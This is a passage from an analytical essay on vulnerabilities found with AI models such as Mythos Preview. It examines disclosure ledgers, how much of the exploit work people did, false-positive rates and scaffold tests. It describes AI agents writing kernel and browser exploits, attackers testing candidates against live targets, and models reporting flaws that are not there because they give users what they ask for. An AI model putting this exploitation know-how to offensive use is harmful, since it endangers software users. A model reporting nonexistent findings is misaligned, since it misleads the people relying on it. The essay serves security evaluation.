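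If so, early samples make the model look less versatile than it is. The reasoning is plausible, but the public data neither confirm nor refute it. Of the 95 CVEs on Anthropic's November list, about 70% are memory errors. The others include login bypasses, database injections and forged certificates. Outsiders don't know the mix among the bugs still under embargo, so they can't tell whether 70% overstates the share of memory errors among all the model's finds.

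Some logic bugs did become public early. By 22 May, maintainers had patched a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, that let an attacker forge certificates and so impersonate a bank's website. How quickly maintainers work may affect when a bug becomes public as much as the kind of bug does. Anthropic has reported bugs to 680 projects, but three account for 37 of the 95 CVEs: wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. These three may have had more bugs than most, or their maintainers may have published them sooner.

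The developer's timetable also affects which bugs the public can see. Anthropic's policy sets a 90-day limit for bugs it reports before 2027, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that had passed the limit and were still secret, and another 168 due within 30 days. By Garrity's July report, more than 150 had passed the limit. Anthropic had not updated its ledger since May, so a sample of public bugs taken in July would have reflected May's data. A large update followed in late August.

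Anthropic plans to publish bugs reported from January 2027 after 30 days if their severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. Serious bugs may then make up a larger share of those published early, even if the models find the same mix as before.

### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic publishes a hash of each find it cannot yet describe, to show that it is not inventing them. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a document. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same one. Anthropic writes up the finding, including the affected code, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings so far, and posts only the hash. When the embargo ends, it releases the document, and readers can check that it matches the hash.

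A match proves that Anthropic had exactly that text by the time the hash became public. Anthropic therefore cannot quietly raise the severity afterwards, or claim a bug that someone else revealed in the meantime. Readers have to go by when the hash was published, because the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier.

A hash does not show that the bug is real, new or dangerous, or that a model found it without help. Anyone can hash a false report. The number of hashes is not a count of bugs either, because some entries are duplicates or withdrawn, as were some of the 7,349 in Anthropic's ledger in November.

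Anthropic leaves the hashes of withdrawn findings on the ledger, so it cannot hide how many there are, but for findings withdrawn before publication it shows only the hash and the date. By late August it had withdrawn 245 findings and listed 202 as fixed, which led Garrity to question the 91.4% true-positive rate it then claimed. The suspicion is reasonable, but comparing withdrawals with fixes is weak evidence for it. Anthropic says it also withdraws findings that duplicate a known issue, and old entries when an edit to the details produces a new hash. The 245 withdrawals were 9% of the 2,736 entries on the ledger, and maintainers had yet to fix most of the others.

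A more serious limit is that the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so a candidate that fails review never gets a hash. If Anthropic published a hash of every candidate before review and later revealed them all, outsiders could calculate the false-positive rate themselves. Schneier again complained of missing detail after the May update, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company was asking readers to trust it. An embargo justifies keeping unfixed flaws secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results for candidates that reviewers rejected.

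### Who counts as the finder

CVE records have no standard field to show that an AI system found the bug, so anyone counting such bugs has to work from credits, company announcements and researchers' own accounts.

One widely reported count is VulnCheck's July total of 1,061 bugs. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) traces it to Garrity's list of bugs reported through Project Glasswing and data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Poireault's headline calls these bugs "AI-discovered", but Garrity uses the much broader term "attributed to AI-assisted discovery", which can cover both a bug that a model found on its own and one that a person found after a model suggested where to look.

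The same AI credit can cover very different amounts of work by the model. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ with Claude's help, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" (quoted in Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). A list of AI-assisted bugs would count this flaw the same as one to which a model contributed 10%. To judge what an unaided attacker could do, readers would need to know what the human's 20% consisted of.

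Many AI-assisted finds carry no AI credit. Garrity reports that CVE disclosures for Google's Chrome browser were running 563% above the previous year. He suspects AI tools contributed, and Google takes part in Project Glasswing, but he found no confirmation of which tools the team used. On GitHub, where CVE numbers rose 476%, no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them. If many of those reporters used a model without disclosing it, the figure of 1,061 is far too low.

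A model can also get credit for a bug that someone else found first. Garrity counted 18 findings on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. The model may well have found these independently, so they still count as evidence of its ability. But someone else evidently found the same flaws, and Anthropic reported them too late to make the software safer.

The meaning of "confirmed" also varies. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five vulnerability reports from a Mythos scan, all labelled "confirmed". His security team found that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability, which received a CVE.

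### Google's comparison of AI-found flaws

In September 2026, the press reported findings from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026 by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that 50% of the vulnerabilities the team identified as likely AI-discovered led to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities.

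It would be easy to conclude that models are unusually good at finding the bugs attackers want most. But disclosure filters could produce the same difference. Suppose that remote code execution flaws were 26% of what models find, the same as for everyone else, but were 2.8 times as likely as other flaws to reach the public with an AI credit. They would then be half of the AI-credited list:

(26 × 2.8) / (26 × 2.8 + 74) ≈ 50%.

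A factor of 2.8 is quite plausible. In Anthropic's May figures, high and critical bugs went from 27% of candidates to 74% of advisories, which requires a factor of nearly eight. These figures measure severity rather than remote code execution. Bugs that people find by hand are also filtered, so only a difference between the two sets of filters would matter. AI programmes with tens of thousands of candidates and few reviewers probably filter more heavily than a researcher with three bugs to report.

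The choice of targets could also explain much of the gap. Google's team prefers this explanation, writing that the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems" (quoted in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). Those programmes point their agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries between users with different privileges.

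The team's risk ratings also make the contrast look smaller. The team rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk, against 28% of the others, and 39% low risk, against 69%. But the share rated above medium was about 3% in both groups.

A fairer test would give human researchers and models the same software, then compare all the flaws each group found before anyone chose which to report. Google's figures cover only the flaws that AI programmes publish, and an attacker who uses the same model on other software may find a different mix.

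### Finds that never become public

All these counts miss bugs that companies fix in their own systems. A cloud provider that repairs a flaw on its own servers often requests no CVE, because customers have nothing to install. Google's researchers said public data undercounts AI-discovered flaws for this reason, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

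The private finds may well outnumber the public ones. By May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also says customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Outsiders can check very little of this, and the companies may have overrated severity as much as Claude did. Even so, a reader who relied on the 126 CVEs would badly underestimate how many flaws the models were finding.

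Attackers' finds rarely come to light either. In another 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The case is public because Google's own investigators discovered the exploit, and even they could not say for certain that AI was involved.

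Zero-day attacks rose only slightly in 2026. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that this was either because models are not yet good enough to find important zero-days on a large scale, or because attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden. He thought the second explanation less likely, because so many researchers are looking for zero-days with AI. The first is hard to reconcile with the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI announced afterwards, at least for the strongest models, which few attackers could use when he spoke. The second is difficult to test, because even when someone catches an attacker's zero-day, the evidence rarely shows whether a person or a model found the bug.

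## Human work behind finds described as autonomous

In 2025 an AI program called XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. *The Road to Top 1*, an account by the company that makes XBOW, says the program "requires no human input". But it also says that staff worked through the rules of companies' bug bounty programmes partly by hand, engineers built a scoring system to pick out promising targets, and a security team reviewed findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy. The founder, Oege de Moor, says in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that someone has to give the program a web address and sometimes login details. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers adjust the system.

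XBOW's claim may still be true of the stretch between the first instruction and the finished finding. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the program appeared to be "autonomous within the scope you set for it". Announcements rarely mean more than that by the word, but readers may take it to cover the whole path to a find. People can act at seven points on that path:

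- choosing the project, and often the part of it to search;
- building a test environment, meaning a working copy of the software on which the bug is reachable and crashes leave a record;
- writing the prompts, and rewriting them after seeing where runs go wrong;
- rejecting candidates that are false, trivial or already known;
- steering an exploit by ruling out dead ends, supplying ideas and defining success;
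- rating severity;
- writing the report to the maintainers, often with a patch.

Developers usually mention that people validated and reported the bugs, since this shows that the developers act responsibly. They seldom mention how many prompts they tried, how long the test environment took to build or how often someone stepped in during a run, and they almost never say how many hours people worked.

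### What Anthropic meant by "fully autonomously"

Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit as autonomous, meaning that nobody took part after the initial request. That request included a prompt that, in effect, asked the model to write exploits so that the team could report the most severe bugs. The model produced a finished exploit after several hours and hundreds of files.

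The definition leaves out everything before the request, as well as the request's wording, which probably mattered. The team write that they might have dismissed the bug as unexploitable if they had seen only the source code, because they would have expected a standard compiler defence to block an exploit. Only an attempt to exploit the bug showed that the defence was missing there. A novice who asked only for bugs might have received a report that understated how serious this one was.

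FreeBSD's advisory credits the find to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", naming the person before the model. The sceptical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) reports that Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview. The advisory and the announcement can both be accurate, since a person did start the run. Anthropic's post includes no log of the run, so readers have to trust the researchers' account of how little they did.

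Carlini and colleagues describe their work on web browsers differently. They write that, for several browsers, the model "fully autonomously" found the flaws it needed and combined them into the basis of an attack. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, this produced an exploit that let a malicious site read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. In another, they added an escape from the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines a web page's code) and an exploit for a flaw in the operating system. Anyone who visited the resulting page would give the attacker write access to the operating system's core.

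The researchers do not describe their share of this work. They may have only suggested the next goal, or they may have supplied the additional flaws. The post's introduction describes a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes, without mentioning any human help. A later passage lists a browser exploit with a sandbox escape among those the model wrote "autonomously". These may be the exploits that staff worked on, but outsiders could not tell in April because they had only hashes of the browser exploits.

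Some human work also comes after the exploit is written. In a test on known Linux flaws, the researchers gave the model a list of 100, and it picked 40 as potentially exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers chose two of the exploits to publish and spent several days verifying them and writing them up. They were very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine, but less confident that they had understood them correctly. An attacker needs only a working exploit, so counting all of those days as work the attack requires would overstate its difficulty.

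### The 44 prompts behind an older model's exploit

Carlini and colleagues say that an outside firm exploited the same FreeBSD bug with Claude Opus 4.6 and human guidance, but they do not name the firm. The description fits Calif, a security company that built such an exploit on 29 March, three days after FreeBSD's advisory. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) reproduces all 44 messages its staff typed, which show what guidance they gave.

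The session lasted about eight hours. Claude was working for about four of them, and the person in charge was away from the keyboard for much of the time. Eight of the first ten messages deal with the test machine, such as which virtualisation software to use and which version of FreeBSD to install. Five later ones concern the write-up. Several messages just urge Claude to continue. One of these tells it to carry on with the remote version and use whatever tools it needs. That message appears twice in almost the same words, and a script could have sent it.

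Other messages drew on expertise. Staff told Claude that FreeBSD lacked a common defence, pointed it to an existing exploit that showed how to finish the attack, and told it what order to tackle the stages in. They rejected at least four proposals that would have been useless or impractical in a real attack. Two relied on access that a remote attacker would not have, a third needed a reboot, and a fourth needed changes to the server's default settings. Staff also had to specify that "working" meant full control from another machine. Without these corrections, the session might have ended with a demonstration that worked only in the lab.

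The log proves that people helped Opus 4.6, but not that it would have failed without them. It probably would have, since its success rate at developing exploits by itself was near 0% in Anthropic's own tests. But Calif reports no unassisted run for comparison, and a scaffold could have handled the prods and perhaps some of the corrections. Calif also gave Opus 4.6 a public advisory describing the bug, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the bug before exploiting it.

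Calif is more open than most companies about human help, though its labels vary. In March, it presented a FreeBSD exploit as, to its knowledge, the first remote kernel exploit "both discovered and exploited by an AI". Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* later calls the same exploit "the first AI-assisted FreeBSD remote kernel exploit". Both posts belong to Calif's series *MAD Bugs* (2026), short for "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs", which the company announced as a test of what is possible when people pair "top models with human expertise". For the audit, which produced 15 bug reports, FreeBSD's maintainers told Calif what to focus on, and Calif's staff verified the exploits it published.

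Even a single prompt can contain a lot of expertise. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes an audit that began with one message to Opus 4.6. Claude agents examined more than 35 source files and returned 39 confirmed findings, three of which became exploits that give full control of a machine over a network. The message listed kinds of network code to examine, along with "any storage target or command processing layers" behind them. All three exploited bugs were in the code that turns a FreeBSD machine into a storage target. The model might have looked there anyway, but someone who had never heard of storage targets would not have thought to include them in the prompt.

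### An hour of review for a six-dollar report

Anthropic has also used people to filter out false reports on a larger scale. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that looks for bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws. In property-based testing, someone states a rule that code should obey for every valid input, such as that sorting a list never changes its length. A program then searches for inputs that break the rule. The agent read popular Python packages, proposed the rules, ran the tests and reported the failures.

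The researchers selected the highest-priority reports and paid three experts to review them, which took an average of an hour per bug. If any of the three was unsure that a bug was real, the team discarded it. The researchers then checked the remaining bugs themselves and filed them by hand. They say this process was more work than the review they would use for their own code, and that they wanted to spare maintainers false alarms.

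An earlier phase of the project had shown how common false alarms were. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 packages and got 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers each scored a sample of 50, discussed their disagreements and concluded that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth reporting. Before the discussion, their agreement was weak, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers reported five bugs they found particularly interesting. The maintainers of one package replied that the supposed bug, an Easter date that was not a Sunday, was intended behaviour under a different calendar.

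An hour of expert review, at the $100 to $250 that Pesoli and colleagues assume, would cost 18 to 45 times as much as the $5.56 spent generating the report. The $5.56 also doesn't include the time the researchers spent reading through the agent's runs to refine its prompt and picking 30 of the 100 packages by hand.

### Can software reject the false reports?

In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this review. They collected 192 bug reports, half true and half false, on seven large programs, including Firefox and Chromium. They asked coding agents to produce a working proof of concept for each report or declare that none was possible, then checked every result by hand.

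Ordinary agents almost always claimed success. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex 85%. The researchers discarded proofs that imitated the buggy code without running the real program, needed an unrealistic set-up, or mistook an unrelated error for the bug. These proofs resemble the proposals Calif's staff had to turn down.

AnyPoC, the researchers' own system, divides the work between agents. One checks the report's claims against the code, and another writes and runs a proof. A third agent, which cannot see the second one's reasoning, runs the proof again in a fresh environment.

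| Result | Claude Code | AnyPoC using Claude Code | Codex | AnyPoC using Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports rejected, of 96 | 4 | 82 | 14 | 92 |
| True reports rejected, of 96 | 2 | 28 | 9 | 33 |
| True reports with a valid proof, of 96 | 43 | 62 | 47 | 61 |
| Proofs left for people to check | 186 | 82 | 169 | 67 |
| Share of those proofs that were valid | 23% | 76% | 28% | 91% |
| Average cost per report | $2.42 | $5.02 | $1.26 | $2.61 |

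AnyPoC rejected 85% of the false reports with Claude Code and 96% with Codex. It cost about twice as much as a single Claude Code run, so the researchers also ran Claude Code twice on each report for comparison. Those two runs left people with 366 proofs to check, compared with 82 from AnyPoC, and proved 56 of the true bugs, compared with AnyPoC's 62.

Half of the false reports in the test set were ones AnyPoC had already rejected in earlier use, which could have favoured it, but it did about as well on the other half, which people had submitted to the programs' public bug trackers. A clearer weakness is that it rejected around three in ten of the true reports, so a developer who relied on it would save a lot of work but miss many real bugs.

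In a larger search, a simple agent produced about 2,700 candidates, and three of the researchers used AnyPoC to reduce them to 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the six firms that Anthropic hired to check 1,900 candidates. The comparison is too favourable to their system, because Anthropic's firms were checking security flaws, and only two of the 121 bugs have received CVE numbers. The firms also rated severity and wrote reports. Even so, three people worked through a set of candidates that would have taken months to review at an hour or more each.

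Newer models may need less checking. In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, credits Mythos Preview with significant progress on false positives. He blames much of the problem on AI tools' tendency to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there. The five "confirmed" bugs in curl, only one of which was a vulnerability, suggest that false positives are still a problem. The software company Elastic has an automated system that checks incoming reports for about $2 each. It agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports, and a person still makes the final decision on every incoming report.

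### Which of this work an attacker needs

An attacker can skip the work that defenders do to help maintainers. Calif keeps its reports short, suggests patches and arranges video calls with maintainers. When Claude found a bug in the numerical library NumPy, its proposed fix was wrong, and Maaz and colleagues had to work out a correct one. Discarding every bug that one of three reviewers doubted also saves maintainers' time, but it loses real bugs, so an attacker would not do it.

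An attacker also doesn't need severity ratings, but does need to know whether real systems expose the flaw. Calif's three storage exploits work through a network port intended for a private link between two storage controllers. The maintainers considered this set-up safe enough to add a warning to the manual instead of redesigning the code. An attacker who didn't know this could have three working exploits but very few machines to use them on.

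The work is hard to do without target knowledge of this kind, a test environment and the ability to recognise a false success. Models now supply part of all three. Claude set up Calif's vulnerable FreeBSD machine, though staff corrected it several times. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a four-stage process from code review to exploitation and states that steps that once took a lot of manual analysis are "now promptable". Attackers may also face model refusals that a developer's own team does not. A reader commenting on Calif's FreeBSD post reported that Claude had refused to write the exploit.

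### Letting the target do the checking

An attacker may not need to recognise false successes, because an exploit that doesn't work will fail against the target. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes exploit outcomes as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Lang (2026), writing for the security company ObjectSecurity, argues that an attacker can explore a thousand hypotheses and discard those that fail, although each failure uses computing power and time and risks detection.

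This works well for some flaws. XBOW tests websites from the outside, with their owners' permission, and checks its findings on the live site. For example, it tests whether an attacker could inject code into a page by opening the page in an automated browser and seeing whether the code runs. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads this work at XBOW, prefers such fixed tests because he thinks people should not trust a language model's report of a vulnerability. De Moor puts the program's false-positive rate at between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. But one company removed XBOW from its programme because the programme did not allow automatic scanners, and a criminal whom a defender notices faces worse consequences.

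The risk depends on how many bad candidates the attacker has to try. Let *r* be the number of false candidates for every real one, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. If the attacker has plenty of candidates, tries them in random order and succeeds with every real one, then

P(success before detection) = 1 / (1 + *rd*).

In the larger search by Zhao and colleagues, the 2,700 candidates included about 21 bad ones for each new bug. If AnyPoC using Claude Code filtered them as well as it did in the test, about five bad ones would remain for each new bug. Heelan's estimate of this ratio for o3 was 50 to one. The detection rates below are only illustrations.

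| Source of candidates | False per real | Success if *d* = 2% | Success if *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, after filtering | 5 | 91% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, unfiltered | 21 | 70% | 19% |
| Heelan's o3 estimate | 50 | 50% | 9% |

Failed attacks on memory-safety bugs often crash the program, so the higher detection rate may be realistic for a well-monitored server. A group with no particular target can move on to another victim after being noticed, unless the failed attempt revealed the bug and led to a patch.

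Attackers can avoid this risk, and learn more, by testing on their own copy when the software is free to download. In Calif's session, Claude first miscalculated where data sat in memory, then corrected its calculations by reading crash records from the test machine. A remote attacker would not have been able to read those records on a victim's server. A live target can be used to confirm that a finished exploit works, but it is little help in fixing an unfinished one. Exploits that work in the lab may also fail elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues warn that their Linux exploits would probably break on a kernel compiled with different settings.

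Undisclosed help therefore inflates estimates of an attacker's capability most when it involves choosing the target, preparing the test machine or steering the exploit. If Calif had published its exploit without the 44 messages, readers could have concluded that anyone with Opus 4.6 and a public advisory would get the same result. Disclosed help can lead readers to underestimate attackers. Anthropic needs six firms because it wants to check thousands of candidates, rate them and report them without wasting maintainers' time. An attacker who wants one working exploit can stop at the first success, so it would be a mistake to count the six firms' labour as a barrier to attack.

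## What the scaffold contributes and what the model contributes

A scaffold can do some of the work that Calif's staff did by hand and repeat it thousands of times unattended. A find therefore shows what a model and a scaffold achieved together, and an attacker with access to the model may not have the scaffold.

To find a vulnerability, a searcher has to look at the right code, recognise the flaw there and confirm that it is real:

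P(find) = P(look) × P(recognise | look) × P(confirm | recognise).

A scaffold can raise all three probabilities. Much of the argument over Mythos Preview comes from tests that measured only one or two of them.

### Anthropic's scaffold, step by step

Carlini and colleagues call their scaffold simple. Each of its five steps removes part of the work:

1. The container already holds a running copy of the program, so the model doesn't have to install or configure anything.
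2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. Starting with the 5s avoids a lot of fruitless reading.
3. A separate copy of the model concentrates on each file. No copy has to decide where to go next in a huge program, and the copies are less likely to report the same conspicuous bug hundreds of times.
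4. Each copy can run the program, add debugging code and test its suspicions. For memory errors it has a crash detector called AddressSanitizer, which removes nearly all the false reports. When the team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found with this kind of check, all 112 were real.
5. The final review by a fresh copy of the model removes flaws that would affect almost nobody.

None of these steps specifies what kind of flaw to look for or which function contains it. Recognising the flaw is mostly left to the model, and in the test on about 7,000 entry points, a stronger model did much better in the same set-up.

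The post also mentions scaffolds that let Mythos Preview turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human help. It doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how much an attacker would have to rebuild to get the same results.

### A function chosen in advance

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE had tested whether much smaller models could recognise the same bugs. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the functions containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked eight small or cheap models to look for vulnerabilities in them. Each model answered once, without tools.

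Fort also gave the models some help. He told them that the FreeBSD function handles login credentials arriving over a network and that the sender controls their length. For the OpenBSD function, he told them to consider wraparound, where a number that grows too large for its storage starts again from the other end of its range.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, a plain buffer overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers that define a model) at a time, and anyone can download it.

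The OpenBSD flaw is harder because the model has to connect a missing check, a wraparound that makes two contradictory comparisons both true, and the resulting crash. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code robust.

This test set P(look) to 100% and did not measure P(confirm). Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. He argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to the same functions. His argument is reasonable for the choice of function but less so for the wraparound hint. A scaffold built without knowledge of the bug would have to try that hint on every function, along with hints about every other kind of flaw, and each extra question could produce a false alarm.

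Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's defences would not apply. They named a suitable technique. But the overflow was too small to carry the whole attack at once, and Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading the attack over 15 requests. When Fort put the problem to the small models, none thought of that, though several proposed other solutions, which he didn't test. He suspects that Mythos Preview's real advantage is in this kind of inventive step, though he expects tools would help the smaller models catch up.

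### False alarms across a whole program

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the patched FreeBSD function. Fort tested seven models on the patched code and published the results. Across 19 runs in total, the models reported a flaw in 13. Only GPT-OSS-120b reported the code as safe every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run on both the patched and unpatched versions, so their answers did not indicate whether the function was vulnerable.

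Larger models raise false alarms too. Fort gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java code that looks open to database injection but is not. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, but most models from the leading laboratories wrongly called the code vulnerable, as did GPT-OSS-120b, despite its good results on the other tests. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and the newer Claude models pass it.

False alarms matter far more in a whole program than in a single function, because nearly all the functions in a program are safe. Suppose a program has *n* functions, of which *v* are vulnerable. A model reports a share *s* of the vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the safe ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is

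*sv* / (*sv* + *f*(*n* − *v*)).

Suppose a model checks 10,000 functions, 10 of which are vulnerable. It flags all 10, but it also flags a third of the safe functions, which adds 3,330 false reports and brings its precision to 0.3%. At half an hour per report, checking them all would take one person about ten months of full-time work. The table shows how much a lower false-alarm rate would help.

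| False alarms on safe functions | False reports | Real reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 3,330 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Recall, the share of existing bugs that the model reports, is 100% in every row. Fort's test on the unpatched function measured something close to recall, and all eight models did very well by that standard.

A rate of one in three is lower than the 13 false alarms in 19 runs would suggest, but those runs were on a patched function, which is unusually hard to clear because it differs from a vulnerable one by a single check. Most functions in a real program should be easier.

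The steps in Anthropic's scaffold can be read as ways of changing the numbers in this formula. Suppose ranking the files cuts the search to 1,000 functions and keeps 9 of the 10 bugs. If a third of the safe functions still trigger false alarms, false reports fall to about 330 and precision rises to 2.7%. A crash detector raises precision much more, because it can bring *f* close to zero for memory errors.

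Asking the model again is less reliable, because it can repeat its mistakes. If six checks each passed a third of the false reports, and their mistakes were independent, only about 14 of the 9,990 safe functions would get through. But the models that reported a flaw in the patched code three times out of three made the same mistake each time, so repeating the question more times would probably not have helped.

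### A scanner built from cheap models

Fort then built a scaffold, which *System Over Model* describes. It is a scanner called nano-analyzer that AISLE has released for anyone to use. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where untrusted input enters. The model then searches the file for bugs, using prompts that describe common memory errors. It reviews the resulting reports sceptically over several rounds. During review it can search the rest of the source code for text that confirms or refutes a report, but it never runs the program.

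The review largely eliminated the false alarms on the patched FreeBSD code. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported the flaw in all three earlier runs, but did so in none of three runs with the scanner. The scanner also received the whole 1,653-line file instead of a single function. Across six models, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unpatched file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the patched one. These figures count only reports of this flaw, not any other false alarms in the file.

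Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of reports passed the review. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from coding assistants. Some were real bugs, including at least one that a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error whose severity is still uncertain. He doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were false.

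These results support Fort's argument that cheap models can find real bugs if a scaffold shows them every file. He reports that the scanner rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had found, but does not say it found the more difficult OpenBSD one. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its own, more complex system, so it is less capable than AISLE's record would suggest.

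### A whole file without hints

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning software, reports a stricter test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each bug and asked them to find the vulnerability. They ran each model eight times per bug. Out of 80 runs, 3 named the right function as the main finding, and none gave a complete account of the flaw. In seven of its eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function, but only after reporting a different bug.

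When Semgrep supplied only the vulnerable function, the results improved sharply. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. Semgrep scored these as partial successes because the models hadn't worked out the size of the overflow, which depends on a limit defined elsewhere in the code. On the OpenBSD function, the two models usually found two of the three parts of the chain. The part they missed appears to be the wraparound, which the five models tested identified in only 4 of their 40 combined runs. In one of those four, the model then concluded that the code was safe. AISLE's hint had pointed its models to this part.

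Semgrep concludes that the models cannot find either bug "without extremely revealing hints". That is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, which three of the five models found in nearly every run once they were given the right function. Semgrep also describes AISLE's prompts as precise accounts of how the bugs work. The wraparound hint did reveal a lot, but most of AISLE's models still failed with it. Semgrep's own prompt was not entirely neutral either, since asking a model to find "the vulnerability" in a file implies that there is one.

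Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test between these two extremes. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, and told them which file to examine. The model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then searched each chunk. The agents could read other files to check suspected flaws. Vidoc prompted them to find real, evidence-backed problems without telling them what kind of flaw to expect.

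Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of their runs, and both found a flaw in how the Botan cryptography library decides which certificates to trust. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL. The closest wolfSSL run identified a missing check in the right place but misstated its purpose, and so described the wrong danger. Vidoc Security got an exact match in five of its ten combinations of model and target, which is less than the title implies. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit.

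### What each test supplied

The next table shows what the models received. For Semgrep and Vidoc Security, it includes only the runs with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both firms tested.

| Test | Code supplied | Other help | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Whole program, with one file per agent | Could run the program | Found | Found |
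| Fort, single answers | One function | Context and a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | One whole file | Briefing, prompts about memory errors, text search | 13 of 18 runs | No result given |
| Semgrep, files | One whole file | None | 2 of 16 runs | 0 of 16 runs |
| Semgrep, functions | One function | None | 16 of 16 runs | 1 of 16 runs in full |
| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model divided into chunks | Could read other files | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |

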